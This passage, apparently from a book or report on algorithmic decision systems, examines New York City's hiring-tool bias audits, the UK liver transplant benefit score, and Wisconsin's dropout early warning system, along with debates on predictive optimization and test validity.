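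Some employers probably withheld audits because the results were unfavorable. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination lawsuit, while ignoring the law cost at most $547,500 a year. Only nine of the 386 ratios the students found were below 0.8, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that four-fifths threshold.

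In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered a larger sample than the students did, including every audit they could find up to November 2024 (116 audits from 31 organisations). In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is a share of audits, whereas the students' 2.3% is a share of ratios, so the two results conflict less than they appear to. An audit that reports every category has 23 ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and they were scattered at random, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one low ratio.

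Missing data make the ratios less certain than they look. 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and a few lacked it for most. If *x* applicants are unknown, and any of them might belong to a given group, the group's true selection rate lies between

selected / (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) / (applied + *x*).

In the city's own example of a CV-screening tool, 170 of 390 Black applicants advanced, for an impact ratio of 0.84. The race or sex of 250 applicants was unknown, so the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues applied the same method to the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The method assumes the worst case for each group in turn, which is unlikely. When they assumed that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones in race and sex, the figure fell to 28%.

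Some audits did not measure the tool at all. The law lets an auditor use "test data" if an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number generator. This resembles the random tool in the translation example, except that here the tool itself may have been good. In another case, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

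Even auditors with real data often struggled to get enough of it. Most employers rent their tools from vendors, which have no duties under the law and were reluctant to share records. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the rules left so much freedom in choosing data that a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Others described guessing applicants' race from their names, which the rules do not allow. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

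### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on applicants to complain, although few would know that a tool had scored them. In an audit published in December 2025, the New York State Comptroller examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

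*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, is the fullest summary of the state Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement. Both work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these bias audits and would gain from stricter enforcement. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and most never reached the enforcing department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditors' independence, the data and the publication of results.

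The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to investigate why so few people complained or to set up a process for finding unreported violations. Better enforcement would still have produced only more impact ratios, since the law gives inspectors no power to demand evidence that a tool predicts performance.

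### Auditing impact alone

Critics say the law let vendors take credit for passing a test that left out the most important question, and there is some evidence for this. When the law took effect, NBC News reported that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor that said its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit did not say how many people in each group had applied. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even though it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. However, nobody has measured whether such claims persuaded employers to buy the tools, and only 31 organisations published audits, so few companies can have had results to advertise.

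There is also a reasonable case for starting with impact. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio from records of who applied and who went forward. To validate a tool, an employer has to define good performance, wait months to observe it, and account for selective labels, since it sees only how the people it hired perform. A small employer may never hire enough people to validate a tool. Several auditors also said that the law had made clients think about their software for the first time. One described the law as a flawed but necessary first step.

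The best argument for the law was that a published ratio of 0.6 could lead the EEOC or a rejected applicant to demand proof that the tool was job-related. That was a fair expectation in 2021, but the EEOC no longer pursues such cases, so now either state agencies or applicants with the money and evidence to sue have to demand that proof. If neither does, the employer has little reason to validate the tool and a good reason not to publish the ratio.

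Employers already have to tell applicants which characteristics a tool assesses. The city could also require them to publish their evidence that the tool measures those characteristics and that the job calls for them. Employers who followed the Uniform Guidelines will have this evidence for any test with an adverse impact. The requirement would have to cover tools with good impact ratios as well, because a tool that rejects people at random will tend to have good ratios too.

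## Liver transplant allocation in the United Kingdom

Since 2018, the United Kingdom has used a score to rank adults waiting for a liver. Deaths on the waiting list fell after its launch, which is evidence that it works. The main objection is to its aim. It counts only the next five years of a patient's life, although a transplant can give a young person decades.

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body responsible for organ donation, allocates livers using the Transplant Benefit Score (TBS). Under the earlier system, the local transplant centre got the first offer of each liver and usually gave it to its sickest patient.

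### How the score ranks patients

The scheme covers livers donated after brain death, which make up about half of all donated livers, according to the charity British Liver Trust. If a donor instead dies when their heart stops, doctors at a nearby transplant centre choose the recipient.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) sets out the current rules. Patients with sudden liver failure and a few other groups come first. For everyone else, the software randomly picks one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the main list, which covers people with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking a list of people with rarer conditions, whom it ranks by waiting time.

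On the main list, the software leaves out anyone more than 20 kg heavier or lighter than the donor. It then predicts two survival curves for each remaining patient from 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood results, and six about the donor. Let S₁(*t*) be the chance that the patient is alive *t* years after receiving this liver, and S₀(*t*) the chance that the patient is alive *t* years from now without a transplant. The score is the area between the curves over five years:

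TBS = ∫₀⁵ [S₁(*t*) − S₀(*t*)] d*t*.

The area under a survival curve up to year five is the average time a patient will be alive during those five years. The score is therefore the expected number of days alive in the next five years with the liver, minus the expected number without it. The patient with the highest score gets the offer.

According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, a presentation for hospital staff, the developers estimated survival without a transplant from 4,519 people who joined the waiting list between 2006 and 2012, and survival after a transplant from 2,925 transplants. As in child welfare screening, each person's record shows only one of the two outcomes. Doctors had tended to give livers to the sickest patients first, so the data contain little information about how long those patients would have lived without a transplant.

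### Evidence that the scheme reduced deaths

Before the launch, the developers simulated how four rules would have distributed 629 livers among 1,287 patients who joined the list in 2013. "Need" prioritises the patient who would die soonest without a transplant, "utility" the one who would live longest after it, and "benefit" the one whose life it would extend the most.

| Rule | Patients who died or became too ill | Total years of survival |
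|---|---|---|
| Existing system | 93 | 4,581 |
| Need | 48 | 5,187 |
| Utility | 95 | 4,779 |
| Benefit | 48 | 5,262 |

Allocating by benefit performed best in the simulation, but allocating by need alone prevented as many deaths and achieved 89% of the gain in life-years. The totals average 3.6 to 4.1 years per patient, which suggests that the simulation also ignored survival beyond about five years. If so, it could not have shown how much the limit would disadvantage younger patients.

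Outcomes also improved in practice. The health service's own evaluation, *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues), found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years of benefit-based offering. Survival from the date of joining the list improved, and survival after a transplant did not get worse. However, the country moved from regional to national matching at the same time. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues suspect that this change and a better measure of need explain the improvement.

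### What a five-year limit does

Suppose there is one liver for two patients, and we can predict perfectly how long each would live. A 30-year-old would live another 3 years without a transplant and 35 with one, while a 65-year-old would live 1 year without and 12 with.

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 65-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 4 | The 65-year-old |
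| 10 | 7 | 9 | The 65-year-old |
| 20 | 17 | 11 | The 30-year-old |
| Whole life | 32 | 11 | The 30-year-old |

Any limit below 14 years puts the 65-year-old first. If both patients would outlive the limit with a new liver, they get the same credit for life after the transplant, and the ranking depends only on who would die sooner without one. A five-year benefit score therefore largely measures urgency.

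There is a case for treating the 65-year-old first even if every year counts, because the 30-year-old has more time to wait for another liver. Suppose the 65-year-old would die before the next one arrived. Treating the 30-year-old first gains 32 years. Treating the 65-year-old first gains 11 years, plus another 32 if the 30-year-old gets a liver in time, so it is better if the 30-year-old's chance of getting one is above about 66%. But new older patients keep joining the list, and the 30-year-old may be passed over for each of them in turn, which weakens the argument.

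Counting more years would not necessarily favour the youngest patients. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compared people who had a transplant with people who did not. The gain from transplantation was 4.9 years at ages 18 to 29, 6.4 at 30 to 49, 6.3 at 50 to 69 and 3.7 from 70 onwards. The youngest group gained less than the middle two because its members lived longest without a transplant. But this study's measure also stops counting at a fixed point, so it leaves out later years, which mostly younger patients would live to see.

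### How younger patients fared

BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported in August 2023 that before the algorithm was introduced, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than patients over 60. The gap had since grown to 156 days. It had roughly quadrupled, but these figures don't support the headline's claim that young people wait four times longer.

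That November, the *Financial Times* investigated the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with a rare complication of cystic fibrosis who had been on the waiting list for two years. Narayanan and colleagues recount that Meredith had learned of the algorithm by accident, and found that her doctors could not override it and that she could not appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that people under 45, "no matter how ill", could not score high enough for priority.

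NHS Blood and Transplant denied that the TBS shut young people out. It said that over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the TBS and 285, about two thirds of the total, through routes that do not use it. These figures disprove the claim that young people could not get a liver through the TBS, but they do not show how a young patient's chances compared with an older patient's.

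A 2024 modelling study made the comparison directly, using the records of 1,808 patients with chronic liver disease whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed since 2002. Researchers filled out the records with synthetic data and calculated what the TBS would predict. UKELD is an older British measure of the severity of liver disease.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 and over |
|---|---|---|
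| UKELD | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| TBS | 706 | 1,317 |

The model predicted that both groups would survive most of the five years (1,826 days) after a transplant. Nearly all of the difference in the score came from predicted survival without a transplant. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely to get an offer before they were ill enough to qualify for a transplant, while many younger patients would have had to become extremely ill to do so. The study modelled scores and did not track who received livers, but its results fit the BBC's figures.

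Older people probably do die sooner than younger people with the same blood results. The size of the difference is less certain, because the model was trained on data from waiting lists, which patients left when they received a transplant. Part of the age gap in its predictions may therefore be an error.

### Patients with cancer

The way the model handled liver cancer was a clearer error. Critics found that it predicted longer survival without a transplant for a patient with cancer than for an otherwise identical patient without it. The formula subtracts predicted survival without a transplant, so having cancer lowered a patient's score. For the first three years, apart from a suspension during the COVID-19 pandemic, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the TBS.

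The developers built separate models from groups of patients with and without cancer, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer group may have been younger or healthier in other ways. By contrast, *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma*, which proposes benefit scores for American patients, uses a single model for both groups. A reader who commented on the article by Narayanan and colleagues cited a published defence of the score, which argued that young people with cancer often have more stable livers and that the cancer may return after an early transplant. These points could justify giving some patients with cancer a low priority, but not predicting that the same patient would live longer with cancer than without it.

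In *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) argued that patients and clinicians should be able to understand the basis of such decisions. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2020 paper for its Liver Advisory Group, records that the committee monitoring the scheme was already concerned about the low number of offers. When statisticians tried to update the model, they got unexpected results and examined the year of registration that it used as a baseline. A later NHS Blood and Transplant paper records that the group decided in spring 2021 to replace the earliest year with the most recent period, 2013 to 2016, as the baseline. A revised algorithm followed in 2022, and Narayanan and colleagues say it corrected the bias against patients with cancer.

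### Errors of prediction and choices of aim

One way to sort these defects is to ask which would bother someone who fully accepts the aim of gaining as many days of life as possible within five years. That person would still want to correct the cancer predictions, so those are a validity problem. They would not object to the outcome for the two patients in the worked example.

| Feature of the scheme | Question | What could resolve it |
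|---|---|---|
| A longer predicted life with cancer than without it | Validity | Checking predictions against deaths and refitting the model |
| Too few past cases of a rare disease to predict survival well | Validity | More data, or a doctor's assessment of the patient |
| Ranking by benefit instead of urgency or waiting time | Values | A decision about which claims should count |
| No appeal for an individual patient | Values | A right to challenge the ranking |
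| A five-year limit on survival | Both | Longer follow-up, and a decision about how many years to count |

The developers said they chose the five-year limit because "data were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one. Their cancer patients had joined the list between 2009 and 2012, so in 2014 none could have had much more than five years of follow-up.

As with the American hospitals' cost score, whether this score is valid depends on what its makers claim it measures. *The new National Liver Offering Scheme* (2018), NHS Blood and Transplant's answers to patients' questions, described the score as predicting "who will live the longest with the transplant" and did not mention the five-year limit. The score has poor construct validity for that purpose, because survival over five years is a proxy that hides most of the difference in how long a 30-year-old and a 65-year-old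 are likely to live. It may still predict days gained within five years quite accurately.

Keeping the limit in the 2022 update was also a choice, because by then patients from the original data could have had ten or more years of follow-up. There are technical reasons for caution, since long records reflect older treatments and distant predictions are less certain. But someone still has to decide whether an uncertain estimate of a young person's later decades is better than leaving those decades out.

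The British Liver Trust explains that the main list also ignores waiting time, because research shows that considering it does not help to achieve the goals of need, utility or benefit. That is a good reason for someone who cares only about those three goals, but the research does not address whether four years in a queue gives a patient a claim to a liver. Nigel Heaton, a transplant surgeon, told the BBC that younger patients' illnesses are not the result of drinking, drugs or lifestyle. The score does not take that into account either, and any penalty for patients who drank would be at least as controversial as the five-year limit.

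Better predictions cannot settle these disagreements. In the worked example every prediction was correct, and the 30-year-old still did not get the liver. A more accurate model of five-year survival would apply the limit more consistently, and might widen the gap between young and old if older patients die sooner than the current model predicts.

### Why group error rates can look equal

An auditor might compare predicted with actual five-year survival and find equally small errors for patients under 40 and patients over 60. That comparison would leave out survival beyond five years, which is the period in dispute.

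An auditor who checked deaths on the waiting list might be reassured, because the death rate became equal across ages after the scheme began, as livers went to older patients instead of younger ones. Counting years of life lost would give a different result, since a patient who dies at 30 usually loses more years than one who dies at 65. Comparing how often each age group receives a liver would reveal the redistribution, but older patients' greater risk of dying might justify it. The auditor must decide what the scheme should achieve before judging the result.

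Narayanan argues that much of the harm from automated decisions comes from a lack of protections for individuals, such as explanations and appeals. Meredith had neither an explanation nor an appeal, and comparing age groups would not have revealed that.

### Who chose the objective

Transplant professionals led the choice of allocation system. A working group began in 2007, and a conference in 2012 concluded that benefit was the most appropriate basis. In November 2013 the Liver Advisory Group, which advises NHS Blood and Transplant, set up a unit to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from registration. The unit recommended a system based on benefit a year later, and the advisory group approved it in principle in May 2015.

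Patient groups commented on the scheme before that approval. *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed* (Walmsley, 2015) gave the March 2015 response of PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that often begins in early adulthood. Walmsley supported allocating livers by benefit in principle but objected that a five-year cap did not reflect what recipients gain. The same problem was therefore on record three years before the launch, and officials did not correct it.

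NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025, after seven years of use. Patients could complete a survey and comment on draft recommendations at two webinars. In a joint response (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025), several charities called for the calculation to be peer reviewed and published in a form patients could understand.

Besides a longer time limit, the review proposed ranking patients by need, including quality of life and other clinical factors, and no longer using age as an unadjusted variable, according to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the draft recommendations. The review also proposed an appeals process, a tool for calculating scores, and extra points for patients whom the standard score disadvantages. PSC Support welcomed most of this but complained that changes agreed more than five years earlier had still not happened. It wanted hospitals to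 keep control of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped, because doctors had used that discretion to help patients who waited too long under the TBS.

These proposals would change the aim as well as the predictions. A need-based score would no longer be designed to maximise years gained, and adding quality of life would account for patients who suffer badly without being close to death. If older patients die sooner than younger patients with the same test results, a score that omits age would miss some of the people at greatest risk. Krishna Menon, president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any adjustment in favour of one group disadvantages another.

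The policy in force from October 2025 still used the TBS. In *Medical Director Bulletin*, Manas (2025) announced that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe had co-written the 2023 letter about the algorithm's implausible output.

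## School dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) warned schools about students who might not finish school. Such a warning helps a student only if somebody acts on it and the action works, whereas a new liver helps a patient however the hospital chose the recipient. Researchers have tested both whether the warnings were accurate and whether they helped students.

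### Scores and labels

Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction scored public school students in grades 6 to 9, mostly aged 11 to 15. The department's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* defines the score as the likelihood, from 0 to 100, that a student will graduate within four years of starting high school. The software used the previous year's absences, suspensions, changes of school and state test results. It also used the student's school and demographic details such as race, gender and family income.

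Each score had a margin of error, usually about 3 points either way. The system labeled a student high risk if the whole range was below 78.5, low risk if it was all above, and moderate risk if it included 78.5. Each year, it labeled about 11% of students high risk and 6% moderate risk.

Wisconsin DPI's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)*, a leaflet for schools, compares the warning to a car's "check engine" light. The department advised schools to combine the warning with local information, such as current grades, and to start with the high-risk students. It did not require any action, so a warning could lead to tutoring in one school, counselling in another and nothing in a third.

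The leaflet claims that the system will identify more than 6 in 10 of the students who go on to drop out or graduate late, and that it will increase schools' chances of intervening early enough to prevent this. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

### How accurate the warnings were

In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) followed about 215,000 students in four cohorts from eighth grade to the end of high school. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The AUC was 0.80, which is respectable but lower than the 0.86 that Knowles (2015) estimated in *Of Needles and Haystacks* when the system was new.

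At these rates, the high and moderate labels together cover about 63% of the students who did not graduate on time, so the state's first claim holds up. The high-risk label alone covers about half.

The scores were less accurate as probabilities. The department told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students who had graduated on time 60% of the time, but students graduated more often than their scores implied. Roughly seven in ten students labelled high-risk graduated on time. The scores still put students in roughly the right order, so a counsellor can use them to decide whose file to open first, but a student who takes "high risk" as a forecast of failure has more reason to object.

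### What a high-risk label changed

High-risk students graduate less often than others whether or not anyone helps them, so comparing graduation rates across labels cannot show whether a label helped. Perdomo and colleagues instead compared students just on either side of the line between high and moderate risk. If the top of one student's range is 78.4 and the top of another's is 78.6, the first is labeled high risk and the second moderate, although the two are otherwise much alike. A jump in graduation rates at the line is therefore probably an effect of the label. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

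The comparison covered 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. A high-risk label raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The estimate for a moderate label instead of a low one was 2.2 points (interval −2.7 to 7.1).

An effect of 5 points would be large, about the difference in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. But the data are also compatible with no effect or slight harm. They support the complaint that nobody has shown the system works, but not the stronger claim that it failed.

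The design also measures the effect only near the cutoff, so a student with a score of 30 might have gained much more or nothing at all. Because it compares two labels from the same system, it would miss any benefit that students on both sides of the cutoff shared.

Limited use of the labels could explain a small effect. About two thirds of districts logged on regularly, and use was higher in poorer districts with more Black and Hispanic students. High school counsellors mainly used the labels to sort incoming ninth graders. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and money to help flagged students effectively.

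Trials elsewhere have not settled whether such predictions help students. In a federal trial with 73 schools and about 38,000 students, early warning systems slightly reduced chronic absence within a year but had no effect on suspensions or the share of students with low grade averages. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports that the systems in this trial also reduced course failure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. That trial tested the advice and the data together, so it does not show how much the predictions contributed.

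### Two complaints about race

In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), Black students from Wisconsin objected that their skin colour contributed to the label, "especially because the algorithm is often wrong". Perdomo and colleagues found a disparity that supports a different complaint. Among groups with an 80% on-time graduation rate, white students scored about 35 and non-white students about 60. A school that helped the lowest-scoring students first would therefore help white students before non-white students who were equally likely to drop out.

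Both complaints can be justified at once. In 2019–20, 94% of white students and 75% of Black students in Wisconsin graduated on time. The table combines those rates with invented numbers of high-risk labels.

| | White students | Black students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 940 | 750 |
| High-risk labels | 60 | 350 |
| Of these, graduate on time | 45 | 210 |
| False positive rate | 5% | 28% |
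| False discovery rate | 75% | 60% |

Among students who will graduate, Black students are nearly six times as likely as white students to be wrongly labeled at risk of dropping out, because so many more Black students get the label. But when white students get the label, it is wrong more often than it is for Black students. This fits the finding that white students got low scores at lower levels of risk than Black students did.

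Non-white students who needed a tutor but were ranked too low to get one lose out if the label brings tutoring, whereas if it mainly lowers teachers' expectations, the harm falls on labeled Black students who would have graduated anyway. The estimate of the label's effect is too uncertain to show which is closer to the truth.

### What a student's school already predicts

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed a score for each student. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size, average test scores and local income, then tested both on about 40,000 other students. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among the 11% of students the full model rated riskiest, and 68% among the 11% the school-level model rated riskiest.

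They argue that the difference hardly matters. If some form of help can raise a student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it can do so for any student whose chance is below 95%, and both groups are far below that. School-level targeting also needs less data about children and allows remedies such as smaller classes. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of its dropouts. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that targeting schools was "much more actionable".

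The argument depends on help raising every student's chance of graduating by the same amount. If a programme instead enabled one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate to do so, it would add 4.9 percentage points to the graduation rate in the full model's group and 4.0 in the school-level model's group. Using individual scores would then make the programme about a fifth more effective. School-level targeting also misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-level model's high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

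The result supports the complaint that the state processed more personal information than it had shown it needed. It also has some bearing on a more radical objection in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is. No test of accuracy could refute that objection, but directing money to poor schools would at least treat dropout as a problem with schools rather than with individual students.

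### When the students most at risk gain least

Suppose a school can help 100 students and has three groups of 100 to choose from. It could offer mentors or weekly grants.

| | Graduate without help | With a mentor | With a grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working long hours to support their families | 40% | 42% | 62% |
| Failing maths | 65% | 80% | 68% |
| Starting to skip lessons | 85% | 91% | 86% |

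If the school assigns mentors by risk score, they go to the first group, where they produce 2 extra graduates, compared with the 15 they would produce in the second group. A more accurate score would not help, because the forecasts in the table are already perfect. If the school offers grants instead, the same ranking works well, because grants help the students at greatest risk most, producing 22 extra graduates.

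In the notation used for Allegheny County, with *Y* now standing for graduation, a risk score ranks students by P(*Y*(0)=1 | *X*), their chance of graduating without help. To produce the most graduates, a school would instead have to rank them by P(*Y*(1)=1 | *X*) − P(*Y*(0)=1 | *X*), how much help would raise that chance. DEWS did not estimate even the first quantity exactly, because its records included students whom schools had already helped.

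Liu and colleagues describe an American programme that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted they would claim benefits for a long time. Predicted duration was largely unrelated to how much the services helped. In Cook County, Illinois, supervising defendants before trial seemed to reduce missed court dates somewhat more among those at higher risk, though the size of the effect varied by race. Predicted risk can therefore be a reasonably good guide to who will benefit, but this has to be tested.

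There are still good reasons to allocate help by risk. Many people think the worst-off have the strongest claim to help, even if others would gain more from it. Benefit is also much harder to estimate than risk, and even a good estimate may go unused. In one large pilot, caseworkers mostly ignored a tool that recommended the most effective programme for each jobseeker.

Sometimes a prediction is enough to decide what to do. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs only a forecast, because the umbrella works whenever it rains and does not affect the weather. Liu and colleagues suggest that large cash payments to people on the verge of homelessness may be a similar case, if the payments work for nearly everyone. Wang and colleagues doubt that such cases are common. They examine a proposal to withhold hip and knee replacements from patients likely to die within a year. Refusing the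 riskiest 10% would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have survived the year. The forecast also does not show how much any of them would benefit from surgery.

### Better predictions or more places

With 200 mentors in the example, ranking students by risk produces 17 extra graduates, and ranking them by benefit produces 21. With 300 mentors, every student gets one and the ranking makes no difference. An agency may therefore do better to spend money on expanding the programme than on improving the score.

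Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compare the two options mathematically. They measure a system's value as the share of the worst-off people it finds, and define the prediction-access ratio as

gain from checking more people / gain from better predictions.

Suppose an agency wants to find the worst-off fifth of a population, and its model explains 25% of the variation in outcomes. Their formula, which assumes normally distributed outcomes and errors, gives these results:

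| | Share of the worst-off fifth found |
|---|---|
| Agency checks 20% of people | 43.6% |
| Agency checks 20%, with a model that explains 45% of the variation | 54.4% |
| Agency checks 40%, with the original model | 69.0% |

The ratio is 25.4/10.8, or about 2.4, so the agency should check more people unless that costs more than 2.4 times as much as the better model.

For small improvements, the ratio of the gain from more capacity to the gain from better prediction is provably at least 1 whenever the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation and the agency can check no more people than it wants to find. Many current systems explain about 20%. Better prediction is most valuable when a model explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the agency can check exactly as many people as it wants to find. Records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers showed a similar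 pattern, and the advantage of adding capacity grew with the size of the improvements.

A ratio above 1 does not by itself justify hiring more staff, because adding a percentage point of capacity may cost far more than explaining another percentage point of variation. The ratio is also based on how many people are identified rather than how many are helped, and it leaves out any harm from false alarms. Both simplifications are unsafe when the label may stigmatise a student.

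### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues object to "predictive optimization", their term for systems that use machine learning, predict a future outcome, and inform decisions about the individuals whose outcomes they predict. DEWS meets all three criteria. Choosing whole schools for extra money falls outside the class because the decision is not about individuals. Amsterdam's Smart Check probably does too, since its label recorded past judgements and not future events.

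"Against Predictive Optimization" examines eight applications: COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, HireVue's hiring assessments, Optum's Impact Pro, EAB Navigate (which predicts who will drop out of college), Upstart's credit model, Facebook's suicide prediction and Velogica's life insurance scores. It raises seven objections to each.

| Objection | Example |
|---|---|
| Good predictions may not lead to good decisions | Tutoring will not keep a student who is leaving because of a move to another city. |
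| The label differs from the construct | Navigate predicts re-enrolment at some colleges and graduation within four years at others. |
| The training data differ from the cases scored | Courts across the country use a risk tool built on a small sample of defendants in Ohio. |
| Social outcomes are hard to predict | With thousands of facts about each child, complex models predicted later outcomes about as well as simple ones. |
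| Technical fixes do not remove the causes of group disparities | At one university, Navigate labelled Black men high risk 3.9 times as often as white men. |
| People cannot contest the result | Many students did not know that Navigate was scoring them. |
| People change their behaviour to suit the measure | One college used dropout predictions to push students out early and protect its graduation rate. |

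Wang and colleagues find evidence for every objection in every application. In 22 of the 56 pairings of an objection with an application, earlier research had documented the problem in the product itself. In the other 34, they rely on partial or circumstantial evidence from similar products or their own analysis. They attribute the lack of direct evidence partly to companies' secrecy.

Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "presumptively illegitimate". The developer, or the agency that uses the system, should have to answer 27 questions about these problems before deployment, so that critics don't have to prove harm each time. The minimum standard is modest, since a system need only live up to its makers' own claims of accuracy, fairness and efficiency. Wang and colleagues would demand more from governments than from companies, and more when people have no choice, the stakes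 are high, or the system imposes a burden instead of offering an opportunity, so a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday would have little to justify.

The table shows that the same problems recur, which is a good reason to make developers look for them. It does not measure how serious each problem is or compare the problems with a system's benefits, so a system can have all seven and still be better than what it replaced.

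### Compared with what?

A school without dropout risk scores still has to decide which students to help. Defenders of prediction therefore argue that a predictive system should be compared with the rules or human judgement it replaces, which Liu and colleagues call the "bureaucratic counterfactual". Rules are often crude and untested, and well-organised groups can lobby to be included in them. Human judgement is inconsistent, costly and often biased.

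The evidence on accuracy favours statistics, both in the criminal justice research that Chouldechova cites and in the Californian comparison with a manual checklist. But Wang and colleagues point out that formulas simple enough to work out by hand are about as accurate as machine learning across a range of tasks. The advantage of statistics over intuition therefore doesn't justify using a complex model that nobody outside the agency can check.

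Public agencies need more than accurate predictions. When COVID-19 vaccines were scarce, American states gave them to broad categories of people, such as health workers and the elderly. A model of each person's risk of death might have saved more lives, but the categories let officials reward health workers for the dangers they had faced, and everyone could understand and debate them. Standard questionnaires do not always improve on discretion, either. Many American cities adopted one called the VI-SPDAT to decide which homeless people to house first. After evaluations found worse outcomes for some groups, its developer announced that cities should phase it out.

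Wisconsin withdrew its scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to districts, Wisconsin DPI said it was pausing the system to explore tools that would meet schools' and students' current needs, and advised schools to rely on local data in the meantime. It did not mention bias or the doubts about the system's effectiveness. Perdomo and colleagues had compared DEWS with a simpler model but not with counsellors' own judgment about which students to pick, so their evaluation cannot show whether withdrawing the scores helped or harmed students.

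## Can the two questions be kept apart, and which comes first?

Researchers checked whether Wisconsin's dropout scores predicted graduation and whether labeling students high-risk helped them graduate. Specialists in psychological testing have argued for decades about whether the second check is relevant to validity. If it is, fully answering "does it work?" also requires judging how scores affect people, which makes validity harder to separate from value alignment.

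### Three views of what validity covers

Messick, who worked at the Educational Testing Service, an American exam producer, gave the broadest definition of validity. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he defined it as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the interpretations and actions that people base on a score. On this view, validity belongs to the meaning people give a score, not to the test itself, and the consequences of using the test are part of the evidence.

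Consequences matter because they can reveal that a test leaves out part of the construct or that its scores partly reflect something irrelevant. A science exam written in difficult prose gives low marks to pupils who know the science but read poorly. If many of them then miss out on a science course, the examiner can trace the unfair result to a fault in the measurement.

Messick does not count every bad result against validity, though. If the low marks reflect real gaps in scientific knowledge, the harm they cause is a problem of social policy. Even his broad concept of validity therefore separates evidence about what a score means from ethical grounds for using it, as *Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* did in 1979.

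Critics object that this concept of validity is too broad, because an official who hears that a score is "invalid" cannot tell whether it measures the wrong thing or whether someone is misusing it. Messick replied that values had always been part of validity and that the broad definition only makes them explicit. In *Consequences of Test Interpretation and Use*, Messick (1998) went on to place fairness within construct validity.

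Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define validity most narrowly in *The Concept of Validity*. They call a test valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. A thermometer is valid because heat makes the mercury rise, whatever anyone does with the reading. In *Validity and Truth*, the same three psychologists say more briefly that a test is valid for an attribute if it is true that its scores measure that attribute.

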